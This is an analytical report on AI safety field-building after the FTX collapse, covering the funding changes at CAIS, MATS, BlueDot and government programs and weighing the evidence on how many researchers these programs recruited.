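| Trojan Detection Challenge | Apparently ended, with a similar contest elsewhere | 2024 | Researchers at ETH Zurich got money for their own contest |
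| $500,000 benchmark contest | Replaced | 2024 | SafeBench offered half as much |
| ML Safety Workshop | Apparently ended | December 2023 | CAIS's review of the year describes other events but no second workshop |
| ML Safety socials | Continued in 2023, then unclear | December 2023 | CAIS helped organize two that year |
| CAIS cluster | Apparently continued | Late 2026 | CAIS features it on its website |
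| Steinhardt's cluster | Continued in some form | May 2025 | His laboratory received a three-year grant for computing |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals | Absorbed | 2022 | BlueDot Impact took it over |
| MATS | Continued | 2025 | It was still training new groups of researchers |
| Redwood's bootcamp | Replaced | 2023 | ARENA, a London bootcamp, adapted its materials |

The trojan contest grew after FTX failed. The 2023 edition attracted more than 125 teams and 3,400 submissions, by the Center for AI Safety's count, compared with 70 teams and 1,210 submissions the year before. The organizers had added a track on red-teaming language models, or looking for inputs that make them misbehave. ChatGPT was released between the two contests and probably accounts for some of the extra interest.

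In 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 for a trojan competition at a conference on secure and trustworthy ML. Javier Rando, a doctoral student, and Florian Tramèr, an assistant professor, ran it from ETH Zurich with half the prize money of CAIS's first contest. If academics keep organizing such contests, CAIS no longer has to. But CAIS's contests may not have led to this one. Computer security researchers had studied trojans for years before CAIS existed, and the grant record doesn't connect the Zurich competition with the earlier ones.

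CAIS ran Introduction to ML Safety online twice in 2023, for about 100 students, researchers and engineers in total. It then built a free course around a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, which draws on economics and philosophy as well as engineering. A newer course on Coursera covers what drives AI development, the main risks, and how institutions might reduce them.

CAIS replaced a course for future ML researchers with these courses for almost anyone. They can reach far more people because they don't require a background in deep learning, and CAIS advertises the textbook course as "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders." But learning about competition between AI companies doesn't prepare a student to run an experiment, whereas students in the 2022 course had to attack and defend a neural network.

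Its newest fellowship continues that shift. Fellows spend three months studying how advanced AI affects society and which institutions and policies could help societies respond. An ML doctoral student might enjoy it but is no longer the obvious applicant.

The cluster still serves ML researchers, if it works as it did in 2023. CAIS features it prominently on its website, but that doesn't show how many chips it has or whether it accepts new projects. A cluster is expensive to run every year, so it depends more on regular donors than recorded lectures do.

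Steinhardt's laboratory had steadier support from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years to buy computing power for Steinhardt, his graduate students and others at Berkeley. That is about $863,000 a year, 79% more than the annual value of the 2022 grant to Hofvarpnir Studios, a small nonprofit. The new award came just after that three-year grant was due to run out, and it went to the university instead of Hofvarpnir. The laboratory therefore kept its computing even if Hofvarpnir no longer ran the machines.

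AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS both outgrew the student groups that started them. Organizers of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge course, founded the nonprofit BlueDot Impact, which took over the course in 2022. MATS became an independent organization and was still admitting scholars in 2025.

MATS had more than one funder from early on. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list a $316,000 grant to it from the Long-Term Future Fund in June 2022. The grant would have covered the full $22,000 stipend for only 14 of the 31 fellows that summer. Open Philanthropy was also funding the program and later increased its support, so MATS did not depend on the Future Fund the way ML Safety Scholars did.

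### Lost money and changes of plan

The clearest loss from the FTX collapse was the Future Fund's own regranting program. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for a trial of regranting, of which regrantors had used only about $31 million by June 2022. The program could not have continued after November 2022, even if the trial had been reviewed favorably that autumn. Students and career changers lost a funder that could approve support for a summer in three days.

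Other funders covered part of the loss. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out about $12.2 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. The average grant, about $37,000, was similar in size to many of the Future Fund's grants to individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund accepted half of the applications that it didn't reject immediately, compared with 4% in the Future Fund's open call, though the two attracted very different applicants.

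Open Philanthropy also invited applications from Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse. Through this call, it gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalize. Goldstein was already an established ML professor, so if his group had expected that money from the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy saved one of the relatively few grants that had reached the intended audience.

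The end of ML Safety Scholars is harder to explain. The Future Fund, which had paid for the program, could not do so again. But a second round at the same price would have used only about 6% of Open Philanthropy's first general grant to CAIS, which CAIS could spend as it chose. CAIS also had other reasons to stop, including the dropouts, the plagiarism and the program's low score in its cost-effectiveness model. CAIS published that score only after ending the program, so it is unclear whether it used the estimate to make the decision or only to confirm it.

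The ML Safety Workshop had scored far better in the same CAIS analysis, and it cost only $110,000. CAIS could have afforded another in 2023 and had reason to hold one. But the socials scored even higher per dollar, and CAIS helped organize two of them that year. It may have decided that a free evening event achieved enough of what a workshop would. NeurIPS also rejects many workshop proposals, so CAIS might have been turned down if it had tried again.

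The FTX collapse may have discouraged CAIS from starting new projects even after Open Philanthropy replaced the lost income. A possible debt of $6.5 million gave CAIS good reason to spend less than its bank balance allowed, and even a small program commits staff for months. CAIS hasn't published the internal budgets that would show whether this happened.

CAIS halved its prizes for benchmarks between the contest it announced in 2022 and SafeBench. Lost funding is a natural explanation, but smaller awards had also looked better for the workshop in CAIS's own model, and CAIS might have applied the same reasoning to benchmarks.

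CAIS seems to have chosen to shift toward general courses and policy research. By the end of 2023, it believed that research and regulation both had to happen quickly and that neither was enough alone. It was advising governments before the exit grant ran out. Its later donors may have encouraged the shift, but it began while Open Philanthropy was still CAIS's largest known supporter.

### Governments and companies as funders

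By 2023, public agencies had begun to pay for work that had previously depended on a few philanthropists. The US National Science Foundation started a $20 million grant program for safe learning-enabled systems, which rely on ML and must not fail dangerously. CAIS said it had helped initiate the program and advised on it. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the program, so safety research still depended partly on its old donors.

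It did change how an academic could get the money. An American professor of computer science already knows how to apply to the National Science Foundation, and university departments value its grants in promotion decisions. A professor could study the safety of ML systems with such a grant without reading an effective altruist forum or meeting anyone from CAIS. If CAIS's account of its role is right, this may have been some of its most effective recruiting. The $20 million is more than Open Philanthropy's known grants to CAIS combined.

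Canada started with a smaller program. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes ten one-year grants of $100,000, each supporting up to two postdoctoral researchers. The Canadian government paid for them through CIFAR, a Toronto research organization. One project, by Gauthier Gidel in Montreal, uses ideas from attacks on image classifiers to find weaknesses in language models. Gidel could apply existing expertise to a newer safety problem, much as Hendrycks had hoped ML researchers would.

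The Canadian grants fund safety research in a broad sense, including work on foreign misinformation, automated chemistry laboratories, tools that help programmers write code, and ways to make language models' reasoning easier to inspect. The people who designed MATS probably would not have counted some of these projects as AI safety. A year is a short time for a postdoctoral researcher to learn a new subject, and anyone who wants to stay in it will soon need another grant.

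Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the largest of these efforts. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, foundations and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million after new partners joined, and announces the first 60 grants. The institute planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. It also offers up to £200,000 per project through its Challenge Fund, which is open to researchers worldwide.

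The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets before expert review. About one application in thirteen succeeded. Few professors worked on AI safety in 2020, but this program turned away hundreds of teams that wanted to work on it. Some of those teams may have been describing existing research in new terms to get a grant, as authors could do for the ML Safety Workshop.

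The successful applicants included established academics from outside ML. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, both economists, are studying how rules, incentives and control over information could constrain AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Hendrycks and Woodside had mainly wanted to recruit people who already did ML, because those people could start at once. The Alignment Project funds some people to bring ideas from other fields, which may take longer to produce something an AI company can use.

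Its funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud computing business and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. These companies can afford to support far more research than the Future Fund did, and can contribute computing power as well as money. They also sell the AI systems that the research is supposed to make safe. Hendrycks and Woodside had argued that companies have little reason to fund safety work that doesn't improve their products, so it matters that government staff and outside reviewers choose the projects.

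The new public money pays for research projects and the people who carry them out. It does less for people who don't yet have a project, such as students who are only curious, because an agency that judges detailed proposals can't easily support them. Courses, mentoring and conference events still help people find a project, and most of those that survived still relied on private donors.

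## How many researchers moved into safety work

AGI Safety Fundamentals, the Cambridge course, and MATS both checked what their early participants went on to do. Many were working on AI safety, but most of the course's newcomers to the field had already wanted to work in it when they applied. Estimates of the field's total size show that it grew quickly after 2020, but not where the new people came from. The hardest number to determine is how many established ML researchers changed direction because of a program.

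### The Cambridge course two years later

BlueDot Impact, which took over AGI Safety Fundamentals, followed up on the people it had accepted onto the alignment course in 2022. Its report, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, lists 450 applications and 342 offers. Staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. They later looked up each person online, surveyed alumni in January 2024, and concluded that 123 were working on AI safety roughly full-time. BlueDot gives this as 37%, though 123 out of 342 is 36%.

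Staff looked everybody up, so people who ignored the survey could still count, which makes the total more trustworthy than one based on survey answers alone. But they searched for "AI safety-motivated work" without defining it further, so the 123 may include people in policy, operations or teaching as well as researchers. The 342 includes everyone who got an offer, whether or not they finished. The organizers kept poor attendance records in 2022 and can only guess who came, and someone who went to just one discussion might be among the 123.

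Subtracting the original 18 leaves 105 newcomers. In their applications, 85 had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot thinks the course helped the 85 find good jobs sooner and that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without it, though its conclusion counts all 20.

At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or about £1,400 for each newcomer and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even £7,500 would be a low price for a whole career, if the course caused the change. But not having planned a career in the field in January 2022 is weak evidence that someone would have stayed out of it, especially since ChatGPT came out that November.

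BlueDot could have tested whether the course made a difference by checking how many of the 108 or so applicants who didn't get an offer also went into AI safety. If 25% of them were working in the field by 2024, compared with 36% of participants, the course would account for at most 11 percentage points, or about 38 people. The actual number would probably be lower, since the organizers had presumably accepted the more promising applicants.

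### MATS alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of about 157 (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% said they were working on alignment, with 49% in a job or internship and 29% doing independent research. Independent research can mean a productive year on a grant or a gap between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and had begun to doubt that it was worthwhile.

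About 56 respondents were doing alignment work of either kind. The share of all alumni doing such work was between 36%, if none of those who didn't answer the survey were, and 90%, if all of them were.

People who had left the field or gone to work on capabilities had less reason to answer. Only one of the 72 reported working on AI capabilities, while about 35 had jobs or internships in alignment. MATS's longer-running career records show about eight safety jobs for every one in capabilities. The records may cover different years, but the gap is what one would expect if former participants in capabilities jobs tended not to reply.

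Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly a post on LessWrong. Seventy-eight percent told MATS that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Combining those two answers makes the result hard to use, because "possibly" could mean a chance of one in ten.

In another answer, 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without a stipend, which suggests that much of this would have happened anyway. Evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to enter the field on their own. MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the effect of the program.

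Later rounds give a better idea of what scholars might have done without MATS. When the program asked them in the winter of 2023–24, allowing more than one answer, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% chose a job at a technology company outside alignment. MATS more plausibly brought the second group into safety work, though some of them might have moved into safety a year later anyway.

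MATS found that 61% of the 36 scholars who stayed for an extension in spring 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months. This figure excludes anyone who stopped after the main program, so it doesn't represent a whole cohort.

MATS surveyed alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. It treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to respond. In its table, between 83% and 100% of respondents in each cohort were at an AI safety organization, but its summary puts the share at "50–80%+." MATS also wrote in the summary that alumni credited contacts and a stronger résumé more often than better skills, but research and technical skills got the most votes, 32. The table omits the first three cohorts.

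### Seventeen programs without a comparison group

Thomas-Walters examined 17 training programs for AI safety, including MATS, BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other similar group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they based their claims on, and none had announced before a cohort began which outcomes it would measure. AI Safety Camp, one of the least funded, was the only program to have commissioned and published an outside assessment, which Arb Research carried out.

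The 17 did not include CAIS or Redwood's bootcamp. Redwood reported its own hires from the bootcamp but not what the other participants did later. CAIS doesn't appear to have published its planned follow-up of ML Safety Scholars. For the prizes, workshop and cluster, it counted teams, papers and users, but not lasting changes in research.

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to get a better estimate of the programs' effect, called a regression discontinuity design. Many programs score their applicants and accept those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike, except that one group got in. An evaluator could look up both groups eighteen months later and compare how many were working full-time on AI safety, without surveying anyone.

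Selection for these programs is imprecise enough to make the comparison fair. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers, the changes in their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best had initially been rated "below average."

Small cohorts are the main obstacle. Imagine that 12 of the 20 people just above a cutoff end up in AI safety, as do 9 of the 20 just below it. That is a difference of 15 percentage points, but the standard error is

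√(0.60 × 0.40 / 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 16 points

so chance alone could easily produce it. Several programs would have to pool their data. Recent rounds of MATS are more promising. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 got offers, and the research groups ranked their applicants, so an evaluator could compare the last people accepted with the first on the waiting lists.

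MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. It doesn't aim to be the deciding factor in every hire, though it said it had been for many alumni. It also said Open Philanthropy had investigated its impact in detail but never published the results. Another commenter suggested choosing randomly among the best applicants for one round. MATS objected that it expected AGI within a few years and that a single cohort of weaker fellows could do real harm to the research.

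The value of bringing people into the field sooner depends on how long one expects human researchers to keep doing most of the work. If BlueDot's course brought in 85 people six months sooner, it added about 42 years of work, equivalent to between one and two additional people with 30-year careers. But for someone who expects AI systems to take over most research in three years, six months is a sixth of the time left.

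### The size of the field from 2020 to 2025

The main estimates of the number of AI safety researchers differ in which jobs qualify and how part-time researchers are counted.

| Date | Estimate | Who counts |
|---|---:|---|
| July 2020 | 37 | People whom a forum author knew to work on alignment full-time |
| 2020 | About 50 | Full-time technical researchers, from a Vox article |
| September 2022 | About 300 | Technical researchers, in full-time equivalents |
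| September 2022 | About 100 | Governance and other non-technical researchers |
| 2025 | About 600 | Technical staff, in full-time equivalents |
| 2025 | About 500 | Policy, governance and advocacy staff |

McAleese made the estimates for 2022 and 2025. For the 2025 estimate, he listed 67 active technical organizations and estimated each one's staff from its website, LinkedIn and published research. The last step was an intuitive guess. Readers noticed that he had listed one organization twice, and a commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team was larger than he had assumed.

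It would be easy to read the table as a twelvefold rise in technical researchers in five years. But McAleese's newer data imply growth of only about 21% a year. Working backwards from 604 active staff gives

604 / 1.21⁵ ≈ 233

for 2020, more than four times the Vox figure. Part of the difference comes from a shortcut. He assumed that each organization had always had as many staff as it has now, so DeepMind's 2025 safety staff appear in the data for 2010. He also found more organizations the second time. The true figure for 2020 probably lies between 50 and 230, which means that the field grew somewhere between threefold and twelvefold.

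The rise from 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025 is more reliable because one person made both estimates in a similar way. This is growth of about 26% a year, though some of the increase may come from organizations he missed in 2022.

Counts of alumni can conflict with these totals. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now have full-time AI safety roles, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in the whole field a year or so earlier. BlueDot probably uses a much broader definition, since it is hard to believe that almost everyone in AI safety has taken one of its courses. Recent growth may also explain some of the gap. More than 2,000 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, though many of them will not find a job in the field.

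Adding up different programs' alumni would make the problem worse. In a set of 647 profiles from nine fellowships, more than a fifth of the people had done at least one other fellowship. Ryan Kidd, who now directs MATS, took AGI Safety Fundamentals and then joined the first round of MATS, so both programs could count him.

### Papers and posts

Counting publications avoids having to guess who works where. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) draws on a collection of articles, forum posts and other documents totaling more than 53 million words. It shows that alignment research grew rapidly from 2012 to 2022 on the Alignment Forum and one other platform.

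That is good evidence that more alignment research was appearing before ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that more people were doing it, because one author can write twenty posts in a year. The Alignment Forum also overrepresents people who already belonged to the community. A professor who switched from studying image classifiers to studying unwanted behavior in language models would have published at NeurIPS and might never have posted on the forum.

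Counting conference papers would include the professor, but it could overstate how many researchers moved into safety. Hendrycks's count of NeurIPS papers included robustness, and a count like that could rise partly because researchers had relabeled their old subject as safety.

### What people in the field credit

Open Philanthropy surveyed a few hundred people in 2020 and again in 2023, including staff at AI companies and safety organizations and promising people early in their careers. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants for recruiting and training, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without seeing a list of options. In 2023, 60% named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

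| Influence | Respondents, out of 329 |
|---|---:|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 |
| Redwood's bootcamps | 7 |
| MATS | 6 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online | 5 |

Redwood's bootcamps, MATS and the online course together got 18 mentions, so at most 5% of respondents named any of them. Most of the influential groups and writers predate these programs, which had reached far fewer people by 2023. Many respondents would have chosen their careers before MATS existed. Six mentions for a program with around 150 alumni could mean a larger effect per person than 82 mentions for university groups, which had thousands of members.

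Bergal warns that the sample may not be representative. Her team found some respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and people answering a funder's survey may have thought first of the programs that funder paid for. Everyone in the survey was working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the survey excluded anyone who had tried a program and lost interest.

CAIS doesn't appear in the published table, where the smallest entries have five mentions. Its absence is a poor measure of its effect on ML researchers, because a professor using its cluster would have been less likely to be in the sample than an employee of a safety organization, and the first ML Safety Workshop had taken place only in December 2022.

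Bergal also collected nine career histories, which she calls "to some extent cherry-picked," but which show how one influence can lead to another. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance after studying at Cambridge. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try AI safety without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people in the field. He did three internships, joined Anthropic, and now leads research at Google DeepMind. Max Nadeau, who had known the safety community at Harvard, went to a short workshop where someone offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. The job led to an internship and later to a position at Open Philanthropy.

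Marius Hobbhahn comes closest to the audience CAIS wanted, since he was doing a doctorate in ML when he moved into safety. But someone had given him a book about superintelligence in his first week at university, and he studied ML in order to work on safety. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund then removed his worries about money, and at MATS he developed the plan for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," and that may well be true, but MATS didn't recruit him from ordinary ML research.

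None of the nine was an established ML researcher who first became interested in AI risk through one of these programs. Most first came across the subject while still at school or university. Bergal looked for people who had recently started safety work and were already doing it well, so she may have passed over professors who moved part of their research into safety.

### From participants to recruits

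BlueDot's figures allow an estimate of how many people a course might recruit. The two columns below start from the same 342 people and differ only in their assumptions about what would have happened without the course. The low case assumes that 11 of the 20 people with no earlier plans, the smallest number that counts as "most," stayed because of the course, and that all 85 of the others would have entered anyway. The high case assumes that the course was essential for all 20 and for 40% of the 85, though the 40% is an invented figure.

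| | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offered a place in 2022 | 342 | 342 |
| Working on AI safety two years later | 123 | 123 |
| Of those, newcomers | 105 | 105 |
| Needed the course, without earlier plans | 11 | 20 |
| Needed the course, with earlier plans | 0 | 34 |
| Counterfactual recruits | 11 | 54 |

The course would have recruited between 3% and 16% of the people it accepted, though 36% of them ended up in AI safety. Even the 3% estimate could be too high if BlueDot misjudged why the 20 people changed their plans.

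80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for all of BlueDot's alumni, nearly 1,000 of whom are now in the field. It assumes that the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, which adds up to the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The same percentage of the 105 newcomers from 2022 is about ten, almost the same as the low case. This doesn't independently confirm the low case, because the 10% is an assumption.

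Participants in the 2021 course reported that their chances of a safety career rose from 57.5% to 68%, so about 15% of the final figure can be attributed to the course. Applying that share to the 105 would give 16 recruits, which suggests that the high case is generous.

The calculation still assumes that each participant hired adds one person to the field. As Thomas-Walters notes, the employer might otherwise have hired someone equally good. If employers would have done so for half the jobs, the course added about 5 to 27 people. But the people who missed out on those jobs could have found other safety work, and participants who founded organizations or did independent research took nobody's place.

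### ChatGPT, company hiring and government institutes

McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot explain the field's growth up to that point. The published evidence on what influenced people's careers is also mostly about the period before ChatGPT, since Bergal's survey mainly covers 2020 to 2022.

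Between 2022 and 2025, McAleese's estimate doubled for technical work and rose fivefold for non-technical work, which began to grow faster around 2023. The number of people on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest rose from 45 to more than 300. This growth is consistent with ChatGPT having made AI a pressing subject for governments and the public, though some of the people newly listing AI governance probably already studied technology policy and added the term because it was fashionable.

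ChatGPT also seems to have changed how people reached the field. Bergal thinks that many more of them came through effective altruism before 2023, and that people now more often encounter AI safety directly. A student who uses a language model every day needs less persuading that capable AI systems are coming. This should have made courses more productive, but it also means that more participants would have found the subject without a course.

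80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to language models but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. It has an interest in that conclusion because it was the second most common influence in the survey and received money from the funder that ran the survey. Its main evidence is also that survey, which covers too little of the period after ChatGPT to separate the effect of language models from that of recruitment.

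People who want to work on AI safety also need employers. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 by 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also expanded, and Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced AI. Many course participants who were looking for work in 2024 could therefore apply for jobs that had not existed when they enrolled. BlueDot's before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of the course from the effects of the new jobs and ChatGPT.

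Whether programs or employers deserve more credit depends on whether good applicants or funded jobs were scarcer. If employers had money for ten researchers but only five good applicants, another course could have filled an empty post. With twenty good applicants, it would mainly have changed who got the jobs. 80,000 Hours says that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but that few of them have the skills employers want, particularly for senior positions. One review of the job market also found shortages of senior mentors and experienced managers. An established researcher who can supervise others is therefore less likely than a recent graduate to displace an equally good candidate.

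These causes can also depend on one another. Suppose ChatGPT made a student curious, a course introduced her to a mentor, and a new government institute hired her. If she would have stayed out of the field had any one of the three been missing, an evaluator could fairly credit each with one recruit. The total would then be three recruits when there was only one. Dividing the credit equally would avoid this, but a funder could no longer tell from the course's share what would have happened without it.

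ChatGPT also brought people and money into the rest of AI. The number of ML papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years, or grown by about 41% a year, while the number of technical safety staff has grown by 21% a year. These figures compare papers with staff, but 80,000 Hours also says that the AI industry is growing faster than AI safety in both people and funding. The number of safety researchers could therefore have risen every year while their share of the ML community fell further below Hendrycks's goal of a third.

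### Students and established researchers

The two best-documented programs allow a rough estimate of how many students and career changers were recruited into safety work. In the example above, BlueDot's 2022 course recruited 11 to 54 people, or about 10% to 51% of the newcomers BlueDot later found in the field. Between 56 and 141 of the first 157 MATS alumni were working on alignment. If MATS recruited the same 10% to 51% of them, it brought in 6 to 72 people. The two programs together would then have recruited 17 to 126 people, or somewhat fewer if some recruits attended both.

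That range includes people who don't do research, and it applies guesses about a part-time reading course to a much more intensive program. It also leaves out the 2021 course, Redwood's bootcamp and ML Safety Scholars. A total for all the programs would need outcome data that nobody has published. Still, the two programs' own evidence doesn't support the assumptions needed to reach several hundred recruits between them.

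The range may also include a few people who were already ML researchers. About 14 of the MATS survey's respondents (20 percent) had a doctorate. If they were as likely as the others to be doing alignment research, about 11 of them were. The doctorates could be in physics or mathematics, some people may have finished them after MATS, and others, like Hobbhahn, had chosen ML because of AI risk. People without doctorates can also be experienced ML researchers. One respondent had left a job as an ML engineer and thought that staying might have made them a better engineer. BlueDot didn't report how many of its 123 had worked in ML before the course.

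The evidence does not support even a rough range for how many established ML researchers moved into safety work. Gates's interviews led some of them to do something new at work, and CAIS gave professors and their students the means to study large models, but neither result shows how many made safety a lasting part of their research because of a program. Hundreds of teams applied to Britain's Alignment Project in 2025, which shows that many academics had become willing to work on safety, but the release of ChatGPT and the offer of millions of pounds may also have influenced them.

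McAleese's method is also likely to miss many such people, because he counts staff at organizations that work on AI safety. A computer vision professor who spends a quarter of the week on safety adds at most 0.25 to the total, and nothing if the university group isn't on McAleese's list. If two of the professor's students later join a safety organization, each counts in full.
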